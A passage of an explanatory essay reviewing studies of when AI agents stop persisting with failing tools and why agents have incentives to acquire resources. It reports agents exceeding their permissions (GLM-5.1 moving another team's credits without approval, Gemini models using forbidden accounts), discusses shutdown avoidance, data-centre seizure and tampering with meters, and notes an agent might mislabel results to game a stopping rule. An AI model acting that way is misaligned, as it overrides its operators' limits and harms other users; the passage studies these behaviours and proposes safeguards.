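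In an exploratory version, agents did the early work themselves, with the first five searches rigged to favour the dead end. Among runs that reached a normal search, more than three quarters then switched for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which switched in about half. However, many runs ended during the rigged searches, and only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached a normal one. The runs that switched may therefore be unusually persistent, and ending too early may have been the bigger problem.

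Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed effects. Xiao and Yu gave some agents this instruction in a separate test, in which a user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The instruction raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points in four models and made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though that model opened more of the documents that contradicted the user's suggestion.

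Agents can also persist too long with something that works. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more often.

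GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to keep brewing a potion they had already mastered. They scored higher than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply in a surprise test on all six recipes. In a second task that measured persistence with a goal, most models again differed from people. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people on both measures. The repeated choice was succeeding, and nobody had told the players that the other recipes would matter, so none of this is escalation. But an agent that keeps repeating what works may overlook its outside option, since it never finds out what else it could do.

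### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent thinks of its results separately from what it does about them, which none of the tests above does. The agents answered questions that require combining two facts from a set of ten paragraphs. For each question, an agent had eight actions, and with each one it could search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer. If it used all eight without answering, it got the question wrong.

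To make the tool fail, Zhang and colleagues replaced its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. They used six versions of each question, in which the tool always worked, never worked, failed from the third result onwards, or failed only for the first one, two or three results. Because the tool recovered in some versions and kept failing in others, an agent would do badly on some of them if it always gave up after one bad result or if it never gave up.

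After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result had been useful. The agent never saw this question, so it couldn't affect the run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failed results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Most could also tell when a result was useful. On first seeing a paragraph that contained a needed fact, four models called it useful 77 to 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, and Search-R1, a model trained to search, called 89% of useful results useless.

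The agents rarely acted on these judgments. With a permanently broken tool, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and answered only one of them. Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the researchers made it answer at that point. On the rest, these agents kept searching until they ran out of actions.

The models may have kept searching because their estimates favoured another search. Zhang and colleagues asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The estimates were wrong in different directions, and the models often didn't act on them. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. After five useless results, these three models succeeded 15 to 17% of the time if they answered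 and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

### Separating evidence from the clock

Suppose an agent usually answers after its fifth useless result. It may be responding to the results, or it may always answer around its sixth action, whatever they show. If the tool is broken from the start, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step. For example, two agents have each seen five results. One agent's results were all useless, while the other's second result was useful and its last three were not. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row will stop only in the first case, but an agent that decides only by the number of steps taken will treat both cases alike.

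The *time-matched contrast* is the chance of answering after an unbroken run of useless results, minus the chance of answering at the same step when an earlier result was useful but the latest ones weren't. It is averaged over decisions made after three to six results. In simulations, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored zero, and an agent that answered after five useless results scored 0.38. A simpler measure, which compares stopping after four or five useless results with stopping after one or two, gave the first agent 0.50 and would have wrongly suggested that it was responding to the evidence.

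Without help, the four ordinary open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found something useful has a better reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the effect of each further useless result separately from that of earlier useful ones. Each further useless result should have raised the chance of answering, but in the three smaller models it lowered that chance by one or two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, the only unaided model that partly followed the evidence, scored 0.12 on a related measure based on when the tool had actually failed. But it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where a limit of five useless results would have stopped it.

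### Telling the agent and forcing it

Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways of getting agents to stop:

- *Permission:* the prompt says that the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- *Stated budget:* the prompt also gives the limit of eight actions, warns that an unanswered question counts as wrong, and shows a countdown.
- *Stated price:* in addition to the budget, each search costs 0.05 points and a correct answer earns 1.
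- *Stated rule:* the prompt gives permission and tells the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.
- *Running count:* the agent sees how many results in a row it has judged useless, and has to weigh continuing against answering.
- *Enforced rule:* the *harness*, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, keeps the count. After five useless results in a row, it removes the search tool and accepts only an answer.

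The table shows the average success rate over the six versions of each question.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Stated budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Stated price | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Stated rule | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
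| Running count | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Permission changed little for two of the models and made Qwen3-8B answer too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result. Putting the stopping rule in the prompt worked barely any better. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule slightly, with contrasts of 0.09 and 0.08, and the other two models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Giving the smaller models a running count didn't make them stop based on the evidence either, so losing count wasn't the problem.

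The enforced rule raised success for all four models, and took Claude Haiku 4.5 from 50.1% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came when the tool never recovered. In that case, Haiku rose from zero to 38%, Qwen3-32B from 2.7% to 26.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 40% to 51%. Sonnet gained only about two points on average over all six versions, which was too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions.

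On success alone, the stated budget looks as good as the enforced rule, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was clearly better. But the smaller models had mostly learned from it when they would run out of actions. With a broken tool, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. Zhang and colleagues tested a later deadline by doubling the limit to 16 actions. The next table gives the results for a tool that never works.

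| Model and condition | Typical answering action, limit of 8 | Typical answering action, limit of 16 | Tool calls, limit of 8 | Tool calls, limit of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated budget | 8 | 16 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated budget | 8 | 16 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated budget | 6 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
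| Qwen3-32B, enforced rule | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The two smaller models in the table used about twice as many calls when the budget was stated, and succeeded slightly less often. Qwen3-32B used 46% more calls, and its success rate rose by less than two points. This hardly matters if tool calls are free and the deadline is short. But an agent with a budget of several thousand calls could waste nearly all of them.

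Stating a price sometimes works better than enforcing the rule. On a set of 200 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 51.8% of the time without help, 56.1% with the stated rule, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the stated price. With the stated price, it answered almost every question, regardless of its earlier results. This worked well partly because Haiku already knew many of the answers, and partly because those runs included fixes for formatting errors that the earlier runs lacked.

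For the open models, combining the stated budget with the enforced rule was the safest choice, because it never did meaningfully worse than either alone. Stating the budget discourages an agent from quitting too soon, and the rule keeps it from searching until the deadline. The combination mattered most for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too early.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent's judgments mattered by replacing them with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same. Success fell by one to three points. But a crude check of how many words the result shared with the question worked about as well as the model's own judgment. Taking the judgment from the agent's written reasoning also worked for the three models whose reasoning usually included one, and avoided the three to five extra model calls per question that the enforced rule otherwise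 needs.

A harness can also redirect an agent to another tool instead of making it answer. In one version, the agents had a slower backup tool that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17%, and its success rate was 5%. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised Llama's success rate to 22.3%.

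The main findings held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, where the enforced rule added 13 to 20 points because a guess is right half the time. When the failed results were on the right topic but unhelpful, the models labelled them useless less reliably (76 to 97% of the time) and still seldom stopped.

### Why good answers on paper don't prevent bad persistence

The results of these experiments are compatible because avoiding escalation takes more than one ability. An agent needs to know that past investment is no reason to continue, recognise that its current approach is failing, and act on that. Written scenarios mostly test the first ability. They don't require a model to notice a failure or interrupt its own work, so a model can refuse to finish the plane in every response and still search with a broken tool until it runs out of actions.

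How well agents recognise failure depends on what they have to judge. In the BAGEN tests, models kept rating doomed runs as feasible until late. Zhang and colleagues' agents had an easier task, judging one search result at a time, and were nearly always right. The savings calculated for BAGEN assume that something ends the run as soon as the model first rates it "impossible", but many of Zhang and colleagues' agents would not have stopped on their own.

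Better knowledge of the principle is therefore unlikely to be enough. The slot-machine experiment had already suggested this, since Llama 3.1 8B often went bankrupt even when its prompt said that stopping was best. More reasoning may not solve the problem either. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode made it stop sooner but didn't make it better at judging when to stop. It answered 97% of questions when the tool was broken, up from 11% with reasoning off, but it also answered 47% of questions before seeing any genuine result when the tool was going to recover after two failures.

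### Setting a limit, enforcing it and testing it

An operator can set the limit using the same reasoning that gave a stopping point for a task that may be impossible. Suppose one search tool in five is permanently broken, and a working tool returns something useful half the time. Each useless result then doubles the odds that the tool is broken.

| Useless results in a row | Chance that the tool is broken | Chance that the next result is useful |
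|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 94% | 2.9% |

If a useful result is worth eight searches more than answering without one, the agent should search again after three useless results, because the next search is worth about 1.3 times the effort it takes. After four, it should stop, because the next search is worth only 0.8 times that effort. If a useful result is worth 30 searches, the limit rises only to six useless results.

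This calculation leaves out the fact that broken tools sometimes recover. An operator with enough past runs can instead try several limits on them and keep the best, but some of those runs have to continue well beyond the likely limit. Zhang and colleagues chose their limit of five this way, using 100 questions they kept out of the main test.

The harness should then enforce the limit. The agent can still supply the judgments, since it is good at them, but it shouldn't decide whether they justify stopping. Discussion between agents is a poor substitute for an enforced limit, given how often pairs of o4-mini models escalated. The operator should also tell the agent its budget. If later training rewards the agent while the rule is in force, it may learn to call poor results useful so that it can keep searching. A separate check, such as the word-overlap test, would help reveal this.

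To test whether the budget limit determines when an agent stops, the operator can double the budget. If the stopping point moves with the budget, the agent is following the limit. If the agent still stops at the same step, it may be following the evidence or just answering at a fixed step. To tell these apart, the operator can break the agent's tool from the start in some runs and after two good results in others, then compare how often the agent stops at the same step. An agent that follows the evidence will stop more often in the runs where the tool never worked.

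### The cost of stopping too early

A limit of five hurts when the tool would have worked on the next try. Zhang and colleagues tested a tool that recovered after exactly five failures. Enforcing the limit cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. It didn't hurt the two weaker models, which made little use of the tool's recovery anyway.

Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how often tools recover late. When the tool was permanently broken, the rule gained Qwen3-8B about 15 points. If an operator's tools either stayed broken or recovered after five failures, at least 59% would have to stay broken for the rule to help Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-32B, which gained more and lost less, the threshold is 36%.

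Forcing an agent to answer also produces wrong answers, which the experiment scored the same as no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were right on 114 questions and wrong or missing on the other 170. If each wrong answer did as much harm as a right one did good, forcing answers would almost certainly have been worse than giving none. Outside a test, the harness should usually let the agent report that it couldn't find the answer.

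The evidence also covers a limited range of models. Most of the comparisons between stated and enforced rules come from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were tested in fewer conditions. Sonnet 5's partial success suggests that stronger models may stop better on their own, but in Xiao and Yu's test Claude Opus 5 got stuck on a dead end more easily than Haiku. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol to check their labels but didn't test either as an agent. An operator using models of that generation should therefore repeat the tests before relying on them to stop unaided.

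## Why better odds give an agent reason to acquire resources, and how to limit it

Limiting an agent's effort can give it a reason to get around the limit. Suppose the agent in the running example, with its prize of 100 and unit cost of 1, has only 20 units. Its chance of success is 55%, and one more unit would add about 1.8 to the expected prize, for a net gain of about 0.8 at the usual price. Further units would keep helping until it had about 35. The agent should be willing to pay up to 5.3, on top of the price of the units, to be allowed 35 units instead of 20.

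This agent has reason to acquire more computation only because computation makes a proof more likely. Acquiring resources as a means to another goal is called *instrumental resource acquisition*. Almost any goal that effort makes more likely to be achieved gives an agent the same kind of reason, so an operator can't remove it just by choosing a harmless goal.

### How much an agent would want

With the best up-front commitment, the agent's chance of failure is 25c/V, where c is the unit cost and V is the value of the prize. Making the prize ten times larger or cutting the unit cost to a tenth therefore raises the best effort from about 35 units to 92. The effect of further reductions in unit cost depends on the shape of the success curve.

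The table shows the best commitment for a prize of 100 on three curves. The last column is for a problem from a batch of mixed difficulty, where the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Each attempt takes one unit.

| Unit cost | Task that takes exactly 25 units | Running example | Problem from a mixed batch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 92 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 150 | 99 |
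| 0.0001 | 25 | 265 | 999 |
| 0 | 25 | no limit | no limit |

An agent that knows a task takes exactly 25 units gains nothing from a twenty-sixth. On the running curve, an agent has reason to use about 58 more units each time the price falls tenfold. The mixed batch gives an agent the most reason to acquire resources in the long run, because its failure rate falls so slowly that a lot of extra effort still helps a little.

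When resources get cheaper, an agent can also use more of them while spending less. In the running example, cutting the unit cost from 1 to 0.01 raises the agent's use from 35 units to 150 but lowers its spending from 35 to 1.5. An operator who monitored only spending would think the agent was using less.

An agent that sees results as they come also has a reason to hold resources it will probably never use. In the running example it needs 25 units on average, but a reserve of 100 would still run out 1.8% of the time. If the agent pays only for what it uses, a larger reserve always has some value, unless the task might be impossible. With a 20% chance of that and a unit cost of 1, the agent should give up after 62 units, so it gains nothing from holding more.

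### The general argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless their designers counteracted this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These aims include self-preservation, better technology and resources. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because people can do things for instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to, as when they file tax returns.

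Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an extreme case in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers to search for a proof.

Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of success, the prize is worth 100, and each check halves the remaining chance of failure by finding and fixing a fault. The first check adds 0.05 to the expected prize, the second 0.025 and the third 0.0125. The agent should stop after three checks if each uses resources worth 0.01, but it should never stop if checks use nothing of value and it has nothing better to do.

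Much therefore depends on whether acquiring resources would take almost no effort. Bostrom thinks this might be true for a superintelligent agent with no rivals, which could send out self-copying probes to collect material from other planets. But he also says that expansion may take too much effort for an agent without such technology, and that equally powerful rivals may already have taken what an agent wanted.

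### What the theorems prove

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources among the regions, which determines what it can do in each. The agent knows exactly what every action will do and chooses the feasible plan with the highest total utility at the end. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that always returns the resources put into it and at some point yields extra.

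Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan draws resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if a "cheap lunch" there would supply what the agent needs to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

In the running example, ignoring the cost of effort, suppose the agent can either take 80 units from a neighbour's data centre or take none. If it has 20 units, taking the 80 raises its expected prize from 55.1 to 98.2. It will take them unless it counts the harm to the neighbour as a loss of 43.1 or more. If it already has 60 units, the gain is only 8.7, so a much weaker concern for the neighbour is enough to stop it.

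The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The results depend mostly on the assumptions that extra resources can never hurt the agent and that nobody responds to its taking them unless the modeller builds that response into a region's behaviour.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count options instead of resources. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define the power of a state s as

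POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most total reward the agent could get starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

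In these theorems, "most" reward functions means most of the ways to rearrange the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a room from which it can settle permanently in any of three states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on a state reached through the room in 18, so a patient agent enters the room three times as often as it shuts down. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

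Turner and colleagues show that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the mathematics to agents whose policies are slightly worse than optimal.

### Objections to the argument

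Showing that resources would help an agent is easier than showing that the agent will take them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these claims from a third, that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The success curve supports only the claim that resources would help, since whether the agent takes them depends on everything else it cares about.

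Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem allows for an agent with other concerns, but it takes the strength of those concerns as given. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, in which case the agent would move resources into it. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the dispute is about how reliably developers can give agents strong enough scruples, which the theorems can't settle.

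Thorstad also suggests making agents risk-averse or putting an upper bound on their utility. The running example gives some reason to doubt both. With funds of 100, risk aversion slightly raises the agent's effort. An agent that wants a single proof already has bounded utility but still wants unlimited computation when computation is free.

Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues count options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who finds this absurd, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, should also doubt that we can learn much about shutdown by counting states. Thorstad adds that an agent pursues its own rewards, and that we learn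 little about it from how it would behave if someone rearranged those rewards.

These are good objections to using the theorems as forecasts. They have less force against the argument from the success curve, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. We know the research agent's goal and can calculate how much another unit would help.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. It would still have some biases, including towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. But in an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think such an agent is more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. This is compatible with the running example, because an agent trained to finish tasks doesn't have random desires. But it does mean that "almost any goal" is too strong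 if it includes every logically possible preference about how the world should go.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusion. In the running example, at least, promoting the goal means raising p(e). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes what seems to me a reasonable middle position, that the convergence claim has some truth but may not help much in predicting what a particular agent will do.

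### What makes acquisition unattractive

Even an agent with no scruples may decide that more resources aren't worth acquiring. The simplest reason is rising prices. At a constant price of 0.01, the agent in the running example wants 150 units. If each unit costs 0.01 more than the one before, it stops at about 51.

Retaliation can be a stronger deterrent. Suppose the agent can seize the neighbour's 80 units without spending any of its own, but loses the whole prize if the neighbour catches it. An agent that starts with 20 units gains on average if the chance of getting caught is below 44%, while one that starts with 60 gains only if that chance is below about 9%. A delay has a similar effect. If collecting the 80 units takes so long that the prize loses a tenth of its value, the agent with 20 units should still collect them, but the one with 60 should start work immediately. Agents without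 enough resources for their task therefore have the most reason to take risks to get more.

These deterrents are weaker when the goal is open-ended. If an agent wants only one proof, it soon reaches the flat part of its curve, where more resources barely raise its odds, but an agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can start on another problem. Each new problem like the running example nets another 40.3, and the agent can use about 35 more units on each one it finds, even at the full price.

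### Tests of AI agents

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether AI agents would take forbidden shortcuts in realistic office work. In one of the seven tasks, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent can reduce usage or request an extension. It also has a tool that could move credits from another team, which it doesn't have approval to do. In another task, the agent could run a job on graphics processors from an account it wasn't supposed to use. The prompts never suggested the shortcuts. Ten models did each task three times in each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

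The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The rate also varied greatly with the conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---:|
| Forbidden, approved route works | 4 |
| Forbidden, approved route works, task described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |
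| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The two "permitted" conditions separate a liking for resources from a willingness to break rules. The agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that wouldn't help them, and they took one that would help in only 8% of runs. These results suggest that usefulness matters, as the theory predicts, and show no sign of hoarding.

Calling the task critical made no difference, although a larger reward should increase effort. Perhaps the models didn't treat the description as a change in the value of success. Their behavior changed most when the usual route was blocked, where the shortcut raised the chance of finishing from almost nothing.

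With the approved route blocked, the team was still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 broke a rule by transferring credits from the other team, but it took only the 500 that the task needed. It wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Other tests are weaker evidence on this question. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that earlier experiments, including RepliBench from 2025, showed that models *can* acquire resources when prompts or extra software push them to, which isn't evidence of what they would do unprompted. They also cite a follow-up to a well-known test of whether models resist shutdown. The follow-up found that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour. In InstrumentalEval, also from 2025, an AI judge scores models' written responses for signs of six behaviours, including hacking and copying themselves.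 *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses that test but warns that a response showing one of these behaviours doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

None of these experiments offered an agent extra resources that would have made success slightly more likely, which is the case that matters most in the theory. The ten models tested also included none from the GPT-6 generation. To test the effect of extra resources, an experimenter could give an agent a task with a known success curve and let it draw on a large pool of computation at different prices. If the amount it takes rises steeply as the price approaches zero, the agent has the tendency to acquire resources that Bostrom describes.

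### Four ways to limit the incentive

Suppose each unit of computation costs the agent 0.01 but deprives other users of something worth 0.99. The agent would use 150 units, although about 35 would be best for everyone together. The operator can try to close this gap in several ways.

An operator can limit the agent by setting a target probability of success. The agent then *satisfices*, as Herbert Simon suggested in 1956, by accepting any plan that is good enough. If our agent picks the plan that reaches the target with the fewest units, a 75% target takes about 35 units and a 99% target takes 115. The operator therefore has to know how effort changes the odds to choose a suitable target. If there is a 20% chance that the task is impossible, no amount of effort reaches 90%, and an agent that kept trying to reach it would use everything it could get.

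The rule also has a loophole if the agent may choose *any* plan that passes, because a plan using 10,000 units also meets a 75% target. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal would be a sure way to satisfice.

If the operator charges the agent an extra 0.99 per unit, the agent faces the full cost and chooses 35 units by itself. Unlike a fixed target, the charge lets it use more units on a more valuable task. But the operator has to keep the prize on the same scale as the charge. An agent that mistakenly values the proof at 1,000 will use 92 units despite the charge.

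A charge also applies only to what the operator measures. GLM-5.1 took credits from another team, so a charge on its own team's spending might have made the transfer more attractive. Raising the charge on metered computation gives an agent more reason to find unmetered computation or tamper with the meter.

Jessica Taylor proposed **quantilisation**, in which an agent samples from the better ordinary actions instead of taking the best action it can find. The operator gives the agent a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what human researchers do. The agent ranks those actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q, with the actions keeping the same relative frequencies as in the original distribution.

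Suppose researchers working on such a problem are equally likely to commit any amount from 0 to 50 units, except that one in a thousand seizes a data centre and gets 1,000 free units. An agent that maximised its own net value would always seize the data centre. An agent that instead samples from the best 10% of what researchers do (q = 10%) seizes it 1% of the time and otherwise commits between 45 and 50 units, which succeeds about 85% of the time. In general, if researchers take a harmful action with probability r, this kind of agent takes it with probability at most r/q.

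That guarantee weakens quickly as q falls and as the agent takes on more tasks. Reducing q to 1% raises the chance of a seizure to 10%, and even at 1% per task, the chance of at least one seizure in 100 tasks is 63%. Whose behaviour the agent imitates matters just as much. If the operator used runs by AI agents that take shortcuts 5.1% of the time, the upper limit on the chance of a shortcut at q = 10% would be 51%. On a problem that needs 200 units, an agent that imitates people who never legitimately use more than 50 will fail unless it seizes the data centre.

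A hard budget of 35 units is the simplest safeguard against a badly specified goal, because it doesn't depend on how the agent values the prize. But the agent still has an incentive to exceed it, since another unit is worth nearly 1 to an agent that pays only 0.01 for it. The software that runs the agent therefore has to enforce the cap, as with the stopping rules in the last section, and the cap has to cover other people's accounts as well as the agent's own. Adding the 0.99 charge helps because the agent then has no reason to buy a 36th unit, although it would still gain from a free one.

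A budget that is too small for the task creates the most pressure to cheat, so the agent needs an acceptable way to fail. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested this with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. With the approved route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could instead complete the task by reporting that they were blocked, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18 and filed an accepted report in the other 14. A reminder to report problems also cut the number to 4. An agent that runs short should report how much more it needs and how far that would raise its chance of success, so the operator can decide whether the extra units are worth what everyone else would give up.
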